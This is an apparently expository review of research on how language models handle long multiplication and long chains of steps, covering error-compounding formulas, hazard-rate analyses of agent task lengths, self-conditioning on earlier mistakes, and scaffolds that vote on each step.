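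These results count against the idea that a transformer can multiply only by recalling familiar problems. Training covered about 0.1% of the 81 million four-by-four problems, and the network still solved new ones. However, every pair of single digits would have appeared many times in training. All the tests also used numbers of the same length, so Dziri and colleagues' finding that models fail on larger problems may still hold for this network.

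The experiment is also weaker evidence about large models than the title suggests. Bai and colleagues write that scale doesn't help, because a network with 12 layers also stayed at about 1%. But they also mention that another group fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters and reached 95%. The difference in model size or training data evidently mattered a lot, even without the extra signal Bai and colleagues used.

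### Is the difficulty in the layout?

A pupil doing long multiplication on paper works with a couple of digits and a carry at each step, all close together on the page, and never has to combine ten products at once. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues from this that the long-range dependency comes from putting the digits in a single line and having the network process them all in a fixed number of layers, rather than from multiplication itself.

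Wei arranges two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell contains the product of one digit from each number. At every step, the values in the grid move diagonally towards the first column, where products with the same place value meet. Each cell in that column divides its total by two, keeps the remainder and passes the quotient to its neighbour as a carry. Every step involves only adjacent cells.

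A neural cellular automaton with only 321 parameters learned these rules. It is a small network that updates each cell based on the three-by-three block around it, and repeats the same update over the whole grid. Wei trained the automaton on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits and tested it on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). It got every test right, with 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths.

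The layout alone wasn't enough. Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, including transformers, and all learned to predict a single update perfectly during training. But when they had to apply the update repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training, their answers were all wrong. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, which spreads differently over a grid larger than those used in training.

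Wei's automaton also had less to learn than the networks that Bai and colleagues studied. The grid already contains the single-digit products in the right arrangement, so the automaton only has to move, add and carry them. In training, it received the correct result of every update, a more detailed signal than Bai and colleagues' running sum. It could also take as many steps as the numbers required, about 4,100 for the longest ones, while their network had two layers for each digit. Wei also tested binary rather than decimal numbers, and carrying is simpler in binary.

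The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bai and colleagues explain why a transformer fails when it reads numbers in a line and must answer at once. Wei shows that the same product is easy for a different network with a different input layout and more steps. Carries in Wei's grid can still travel the length of the number, but they move one cell at a time, and Wei doesn't count this as long-range dependency. A language model usually can't control how its input is arranged, but it can write out its working, which gives it more steps with only a few digits to handle in each.

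### Reasoning models and larger numbers

Written working makes a large difference to recent models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares several of them on the same multiplication problems with different amounts of reasoning. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
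|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% |

With little reasoning, GPT-5 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with more reasoning it got more than twice as many answers right as Gemini. A model's ability to multiply directly is therefore a poor guide to how well it can multiply when it writes out the steps.

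Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will multiply accurately. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models ten products of two five-digit numbers, three times each. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got all 30 answers right and GPT-4o got two. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, got only four right, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, got 28.

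Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how accuracy falls as numbers get longer. They define the arithmetic load of a problem as its total number of digits times the number that aren't zero. For 904 × 74, the load is 5 × 4 = 20. If no digit is zero, three-by-three digits give a load of 36, four-by-four 64 and five-by-five 100. They fitted a curve to each model's results, and those curves give these estimates for problems written in ordinary numerals:

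| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |

The curves fit only moderately well, so the figures are approximate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't in the table because it made no mistakes at any load up to 100. In a test with longer numbers, its accuracy began to fall at a load of about 360, or roughly ten-by-ten digits. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, so at least part of its advantage probably comes from writing out more of its working. That would also explain how o1, an older model, could solve five-by-five problems that GPT-5.4 fails here.

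Balter and colleagues also presented the problems as images and audio. Models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even when they got the products wrong, so most of the errors came from the calculation.

*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test whose latest results date from June 2026, provides more recent but less systematic evidence. Each model attempts seven fixed products five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. In May 2025, no model had solved the largest product, but a rounding error had made its answer key wrong, and sanand0 didn't retest the older models. The digits of both numbers in that product run in order, so it may well appear in training text.

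None of these studies compares the same models with and without a calculator at each number of digits. Balter and colleagues leave tools for future work, and Bai and colleagues warn that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be using tools. With a calculator, number length should matter much less, because the model only has to copy the numbers correctly, request the product and report it. A tool can also help without doing any arithmetic. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes training state-space models to do long multiplication with pointers that move from digit to digit and an external memory for results and carries. The model still multiplies and adds, but it never has to find the right digits in a long line of text.

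By mid-2026, multiplying two three-digit numbers was no longer a serious test for leading models, and the best could multiply much longer numbers if they wrote out their working. The 2023 results are still a fair description of GPT-4 and GPT-3. Dziri and colleagues also suggest more broadly that transformers have an inherent limit, and they support this with a mathematical argument about growing errors, but they don't identify a size at which models must fail. GPT-4 failed 41% of three-by-three-digit problems, which involve nine single-digit products, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes began at around a hundred products.

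## How errors accumulate over a chain of steps

Multiplying longer numbers takes more steps, so a model would fail more often even if no step became harder. A simple formula shows how large this effect is. Let p be the probability that a model gets a step right. If p is the same at every step, mistakes at different steps are independent, and the model never recovers from a mistake, then it completes n steps without an error with probability

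p × p × … × p = pⁿ

The independence baseline extends from two steps to n. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right would complete ten steps correctly about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time.

The horizon length H is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy (p) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
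|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

When the probability p of getting each step right is close to 1, the 50% horizon (the number of steps a model can finish half the time) is about 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

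### One formula, two conclusions

In a March 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, are doomed. In LeCun's 2023 posts about the talk, e is the probability that any given token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun accepted that training can reduce e, but he thought only models that don't write token by token could avoid the problem. LeCun (2024) repeated the formula in slides for a Harvard talk, called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and cited Dziri and colleagues' paper. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he still held this view in September 2025 and proposed JEPA, an alternative design that predicts abstract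 representations instead of tokens.

Sinha and colleagues start from the same assumptions, which they credit to LeCun, and reach a hopeful conclusion. Raising step accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point lengthens the 50% horizon by less than a tenth of a step if p was 90%, by about 8 steps if it was 99%, and by about 347 steps if it was 99.8%. Each doubling of the horizon requires halving the error rate, which would take step accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%. This is why they think short tests can hide progress.

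The two sides agree about the mathematics. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter complains that halving a model's error rate "merely doubles" the length of its coherent text. Sinha and colleagues regard the same doubling as a large return on a small improvement. Which reaction is right depends on whether error rates fall as fast as people want to lengthen the tasks.

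LeCun's argument also assumes that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether these assumptions hold in real systems, especially when a verifier checks the model's work. If a formula that includes recovery fits the data better, LeCun's argument does not describe those systems accurately.

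LeCun's definition of e makes this hard to judge because it depends on whether the tree of correct answers includes text with corrected mistakes. Suppose a model writes that 904 × 4 is 3,614, then corrects this to 3,616 and finishes with the right product. If the tree includes such text, e counts only the mistakes that the model fails to correct, and could be far lower than the rate of wrong digits. If the tree excludes it, (1 − e)ⁿ gives the chance of writing an answer with no mistakes, but a model can still reach the right product after making one.

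The commenter on LeCun's argument doubted that models could learn to make such corrections, because the training text would have to contain huge numbers of language-model mistakes, each followed by a correction. Reinforcement learning is another way for a model to practice, because it learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers proposed this remedy as early as 2015.

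### Adding recovery

Recovery changes the long-run result completely. Let e now be the probability that a model in a correct state makes a mistake at the next step, and c the probability that a model in a wrong state gets back to a correct one. After n steps, the model can be in a correct state because it was correct before and made no mistake, or because it was wrong before and recovered. If sₙ is the probability of being correct after n steps, then

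sₙ = (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − e − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

Over many steps, sₙ settles at the level where as many runs recover as go wrong. Setting sₙ equal to sₙ₋₁ gives that level as c / (c + e). For a model that starts in a correct state and makes a mistake on 1% of steps, the results are:

| Steps | No recovery | c = 0.001 | c = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 39% | 90% |
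| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 9% | 90% |
| Limit | 0% | 9% | 90% |

The model in the last column makes mistakes as often as the others, but it corrects each one after about 11 steps on average, whereas the model in the middle column takes about 1,000.

Credit for recovering from an error depends on the scoring rule. Sinha and colleagues' task accuracy gives none, so all three models would score the same. That is reasonable for a series of bank transfers but too strict for a programmer who fixes a bug before handing over the code.

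A constant c also assumes that the model has some chance of undoing every mistake. Some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If an agent makes a permanent mistake on 0.1% of steps, only about 37% of its runs get through 1,000 steps without one, however well it repairs its other mistakes. Even a small share of permanent mistakes makes the success rate fall exponentially with length again, though more slowly.

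### What the proofs assume about recovery

Dziri and colleagues base their mathematical argument about growing errors on two results. The first covers tasks that apply the same operation to n separate inputs and then combine the results, as long multiplication does when it produces several rows and adds them. They assume that the combining step is perfect and that errors in the parts are independent. If each part has probability e of being wrong, all n parts are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The final answer can also be right if wrong parts happen to combine into the right answer, for example if one row is too large by 10 and another is too small by 10. If such a coincidence is unlikely, the chance of success falls exponentially with n towards the small probability of a coincidence.

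The second result covers an operation applied again and again to its own output. It uses the recovery formula above, with an upper limit in place of the equals sign because c is the largest possible chance of recovery. For a very long chain, the probability of failure is therefore at least 1 − c/(c + e). (The paper states that the probability of error "decreases" exponentially in both cases, but its formulas show that the probability of success decreases. The printed inequality for the second result also lacks a final term, −c/(c + e), although the limit given beside it is correct.)

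The paper's pessimistic conclusion depends on assuming that c is much smaller than e. The paper justifies this by treating c as the chance that the next operation happens to turn a wrong intermediate value into the right result, which is rare in arithmetic. But a model that rereads its working can notice and correct mistakes, so its c could be larger than its e. The same formula would then allow success most of the time on tasks of any length. The paper recommends methods that let a model refine its answers, though it predicts that writing word by word will limit recovery.

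Dziri and colleagues state that their results apply to any system that estimates the steps well but imperfectly, which would include a careful person working by hand. The proofs don't rely on attention, layers or any other feature of a transformer. They also don't establish how large e is. If a model made a mistake in one step out of 10,000, it would still complete a hundred steps correctly 99% of the time. Whether the limit matters for a real task depends on the values of e and c, which have to be measured.

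### An experiment with only easy steps

The running sum, which requires no outside knowledge or planning, is one way to measure these errors. Sinha and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three of Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. Each model completed 100 separate runs, in which it had to give the new total immediately after each word, without written reasoning.

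All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% step accuracy, this would have taken 69 turns. Falling to 50% in 15 turns corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%, so the model evidently became less reliable after its first step. The researchers counted format violations as errors alongside arithmetic mistakes, and around a tenth of samples broke the required answer format. Qwen3-8B broke it more often, sometimes by writing out the addition in the space reserved for the total.

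Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, although the prompt gave every model the same information, which suggests that larger models used it more reliably. When the operations were tested separately, the models were almost perfect over long runs at looking up a number or adding two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Each step of the full task therefore involves several operations, which the models had trouble combining.

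### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could have declined from turn to turn because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlling how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Length alone reduced the smaller models' accuracy, which was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct. At a fixed length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to continue text in the most likely way, since earlier wrong totals make another wrong total a more likely continuation.

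Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but lost accuracy as the researchers added errors to those answers.

However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell so quickly. A run fails at its first mistake, and until then its history contains no mistakes to influence the model. The fall must have other causes, such as the lengthening text. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that can survive a few mistakes, because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

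Step accuracy here would also penalize a model for correcting a wrong total. This probably had little effect on the scores of the models that answered immediately, since they could not add up a hundred numbers at once.

Training a model to reason at length seems to remove the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether none or all of the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. The models' written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

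Simpler remedies had mixed results:

- Asking the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, without special training, left them vulnerable to earlier mistakes.
- Telling models to recheck the total at each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the space available for the conversation sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
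- Removing older turns from the prompt helped, because the task needs only the latest total. It would do harm in a task where an early detail matters later.

To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that need tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) looked like self-conditioning. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the skill to do anything else. Finding out whether the earlier mistake caused the later ones would require changing the history, as the running-sum experiment did.

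### Longer chains with written reasoning

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on lookups of up to ten hops suggests that newer models may have passed this limit, although the tasks differ. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 steps. Other reasoning models from 2025 got further, and the formula gives the constant error rate that would produce each result:

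| Model | Steps in one turn, at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These lengths aren't comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because they use an 80% threshold instead of 50% and the model does all the additions in one turn. If GPT-5's error rate were constant, its 50% horizon would be about 6,800 steps. The lengths are also rough, since cost limited the tests of frontier models to between 20 and 50 runs.

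The implied rate in the last column covers only the mistakes that the models left uncorrected. Only the final total counted, so a model could make a mistake in its reasoning, correct it and still pass. This rate is what matters to someone who wants the total, but it doesn't separate the effect of careful addition from that of successful checking.

Adding a list of numbers is also easier to shorten than many procedures, because the order doesn't matter and a network could in principle add several numbers at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore ran a second test, multiplying 2-by-2 grids of numbers (matrices), where a network is much less likely to find such a shortcut. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models could multiply many more with it. The failure at two is less surprising given that each matrix multiplication takes several smaller multiplications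 and additions.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, but the time a person needs for a task can stand in for the number of steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave agents 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and recorded how long people took to do them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. This risk is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail.

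A constant hazard gives every agent a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The formula for horizon length still applies, with minutes in place of steps, and it predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

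High reliability would be possible only on much shorter tasks. The 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. (Ord's list gives a seventieth for both, but his formula shows that the second is a misprint.) For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these horizons would be tasks that take a human 51 seconds and 5 seconds.

Ord judged that his one-parameter curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve, though he hadn't yet done a formal statistical test. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that current agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The second inference doesn't follow from the shape of the curve, because an agent that repaired nine out of ten mistakes would also fail at a constant rate if the mistakes it couldn't repair occurred at random.

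People's results did not fit a constant hazard. They succeeded on about 50% of 90-minute tasks. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. This may be because they were better at correcting themselves. Ord also pointed out that the data combined people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly even if each person had a constant hazard.

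In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of finishing a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer time scales but about the same k.

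The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour, the curves predict:

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody yet knows the length of task that agents can complete with 99% reliability. METR's data contain too few failures on very easy tasks to decide between the curves.

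### Easy tasks and hard tasks of the same length

A value of k below 1 may mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but it could also arise because some tasks are easier than others, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.2% risk of failure per minute and the other half 5%, whatever their length. The average risk starts at 2.6% per minute. After an hour, most agents on the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among those still going is only 0.4% per minute. A curve fitted to all the tasks would show the risk falling over time, even though it stayed constant within each task.

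Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that many log-logistic curves, the kind METR uses, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. This is true of all such curves that fall gradually enough. The same curves could even come from tasks whose hazard rises. In a simulation where each task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied between tasks, the fitted k was 0.53, close to the values that had persuaded Ord.

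Repeating each task can distinguish between the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, a model is as likely to complete a 30-minute task twice as to complete one 60-minute task of the same difficulty. It is less likely to complete the long task if the hazard rises with time, and more likely if the hazard falls. Zhao therefore compares how often two runs of a task both succeed with how often one run of a longer task succeeds.

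Zhao analyzed METR's published results from many repeated runs. In the main analyses, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, comparisons between runs started at different times suggested a rising hazard. Results from the newer data set were less consistent. When Zhao kept only tasks whose lengths were measured by timing people rather than estimated, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

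This method assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute as short ones. Interpreting the result as a change during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. If a two-hour task is usually more than twice as hard as a one-hour task, the hazard would appear to rise even if agents did not get worse as they worked. The paper is a single-author preprint. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports having personally checked the proofs and results.

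A simpler statistic from the same data supports the idea that tasks of similar length differ greatly. Zhao cites an analysis which found that a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent that fails a task every time has probably met something it can't do. Random slips at a steady rate would produce more mixed results, so pⁿ describes that kind of failure poorly.

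### Runs that derail

Studies that follow an agent through a long run also find patterns that a constant error rate doesn't explain. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a simple assumption that researchers can compare their data against. The survey finds that outcomes tend to be bimodal, with a run either going well or going badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

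That conclusion rests on only a few of the papers. One found signs of trouble in coding agents' runs before they failed, so the risk of failure varied during a run. Another found that coding agents often located the right part of a program but failed at a later stage. The third, Vending-Bench, had models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely recovered.

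A split between success and failure is consistent with pⁿ, because if a single mistake ends a task, every run is either intact or lost at any given moment. The vending-machine results are more informative because profit can take many values. If small, independent mistakes each cost a little money, most runs would end with similar profits. Mostly good results with occasional disasters suggest that c varies greatly between mistakes, and that agents easily repair ordinary ones but almost never escape certain loops. These meltdowns weren't clearly linked to the model's context window filling up, so a larger window might not prevent them.

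## What narrows the gap

Each remedy addresses a particular cause of failure. Written reasoning helps when a model can recall two facts separately but can't combine them in a single pass. Splitting a long task into separate calls to the model, and voting on each step, reduces the errors that accumulate. Training on tasks that require several skills together can teach a model to combine skills it has learned only separately.

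### Writing down the intermediate answer

When the model writes down "John Lennon", the Imagine question becomes two single lookups. This should help if the name would otherwise have appeared too late, and also if the later layers lack the fact about Lennon's wife. But the model still has to work out which lookups to do.

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) compared a model's own reasoning with sub-questions that the tester supplies. Each of their two-hop questions needs two documents, sometimes in different languages. One question asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one gives her position as chief of protocol. The researchers discarded questions that the models could answer with a document missing, which makes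 memorised answers unlikely.

Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes answered both sub-questions correctly but failed the joined question. Such cases made up at most 18% of its wrong answers, when everything was in Chinese, and between 5% and 11% when the documents were in mixed languages. These percentages aren't comparable with the gaps reported earlier, because they are shares of the wrong answers only. In the invented example of 100 questions, 24 of the 56 wrong answers, or 43%, were failures of this kind.

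Meng and colleagues then tried two remedies on these failures. Telling the model to think step by step helped only partly. In the other method, the model answers the first sub-question, then the second with its earlier answer filled in, and finally the whole question, given both sub-questions and answers. This raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the expected answer, from 7.16% to 39.77%. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model may split a question in the wrong place when it reasons on its own. They don't offer the second method as a practical tool, because it relies on sub-questions supplied by the dataset.

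A score of about 40% is still surprisingly low, since at the last stage the model only has to repeat the answer to the second sub-question, which is also the answer to the whole question. Supplying the correct answers to both sub-questions made little difference on these failures, so much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from the wording or language of the answers, or from strict scoring. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because the researchers selected questions that the model had failed, and almost any change of prompt would lead it to answer a few of them correctly.

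The model could also answer the whole question correctly without naming the bridge entity. On Chinese questions with mixed-language documents, it failed the first sub-question in 33% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. It still used the first document in these cases, since removing that document's words made the correct answer less likely. Making the model write down a bridge entity could hurt its performance on such questions if it writes the wrong name. The three-stage method still raised scores in all five languages on the full set of questions.

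Gemma 3 27B has no special training in long reasoning. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a trained thinking mode helps more than a step-by-step instruction, at least on long questions.

### One step per call

Written reasoning keeps every intermediate result in the model's context, including the wrong ones. A scaffold, the software that runs a model and controls its input, can instead start a new call for each step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this on two puzzles. The prompt included a winning strategy, so the models only had to carry it out.

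In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers start on opposite sides of an empty cell in a single row. The two colours must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13.

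The models could write the whole solution in one response, or make as many moves as they chose before restarting from the current position. Atomic decomposition generally worked best: each call received only the strategy and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. Because restarting also keeps the text from growing without limit, Pushkin and Abbé attribute most of atomic decomposition's benefit to isolating the steps rather than to shortening the text. Isolation also removes the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, since the input to each call leaves out the earlier mistakes.

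But it also removes the chance of recovery. If one call loses a checker, the next receives a board with a missing piece and no record of how many there should be, so c is zero in the recovery formula. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. The scaffold therefore has to catch a mistake before passing the position on.

### Voting on each step

The scaffold can catch mistakes by asking for each step several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a step wrong with probability e, and its errors on separate attempts are independent. A majority of three is wrong if two or three of the attempts are wrong, which has probability

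3e²(1 − e) + e³

If e is 1%, this is about 0.03%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake rises from 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, to 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. With five votes it would be about 99%. (The calculation assumes that all wrong attempts agree with each other. If they differ, voting does slightly better.)

The votes have to come after each step. Running the whole task three times and comparing the final answers would be almost useless here, because all three runs would very likely fail. On the running sum, Sinha and colleagues found that combining parallel answers didn't match the gains from using a larger model.

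Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting at each step to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It completed the task without an error.

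If a model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing the task. For the 20-disk puzzle, the results are:

| Required lead | Step error of 1% | Step error of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no check) | about 0% | about 0% |
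| 2 votes | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate from a sample of steps. They chose a lead of three votes, the smallest that should give at least a 95% chance of success.

With at least three votes per step, the task took at least 3.1 million calls, and probably not many more, since few steps needed many more than three votes. The cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of that number. If a single call is wrong 0.1% of the time, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 1,000 times less likely. The cost rises much faster if each call has to do several moves, because the votes have to match on the whole series of moves. Cheaper models can be the better choice, and the researchers estimate that GPT-4.1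 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also solve this puzzle by writing a short program, but they wanted to test how reliably a model can execute a long series of steps. They supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so the result doesn't show that a model could plan a million-step task.

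### When the votes share a mistake

Voting fails when every attempt makes the same mistake. Suppose the average error rate is still 1%, but some of the errors occur on steps that the model gets wrong every time. The chance of completing 1,000 steps then falls quickly:

| Errors common to every attempt | Three votes per step | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% |
| One in ten | 29% | 37% |
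| Half | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| All | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Even if only a tenth of the errors are shared, no number of votes can raise the success rate above 37%. A tester who knew only the average step accuracy would have predicted the same three-vote success rate, 74%, for every row.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step was wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The error rate was around one in a thousand for short responses but about 10% for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. The scaffold therefore discarded any response that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and sampled a new one. This improved average accuracy slightly, but the more important effect was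 that it reduced shared errors.

In Checkers Jumping, shared errors blocked the models completely. Most steps were almost always right, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time in puzzles with n = 12 or more. It usually dropped a red checker when copying a long row of them, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. If a model is wrong 60% of the time and always in the same way, a majority vote of three samples is wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely.

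LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, starts by asking for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, the scaffold accepts them. If not, it asks the model to continue for eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before. It discards any continuation that contradicts the move already made, and the remaining ones vote on the next move until one option leads by three. These are the shares of puzzles that the models solved:

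| Model and puzzle size | One step per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle at n = 14 but few at n = 13, although the smaller puzzle takes fewer moves. Success depends on whether the puzzle contains a position that the model consistently misreads, not on length alone.

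Looking ahead helps because the same step can be easier from a different starting point. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step at n = 15 right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The hard steps also differed between models, so mixing models in the vote might avoid some shared errors.

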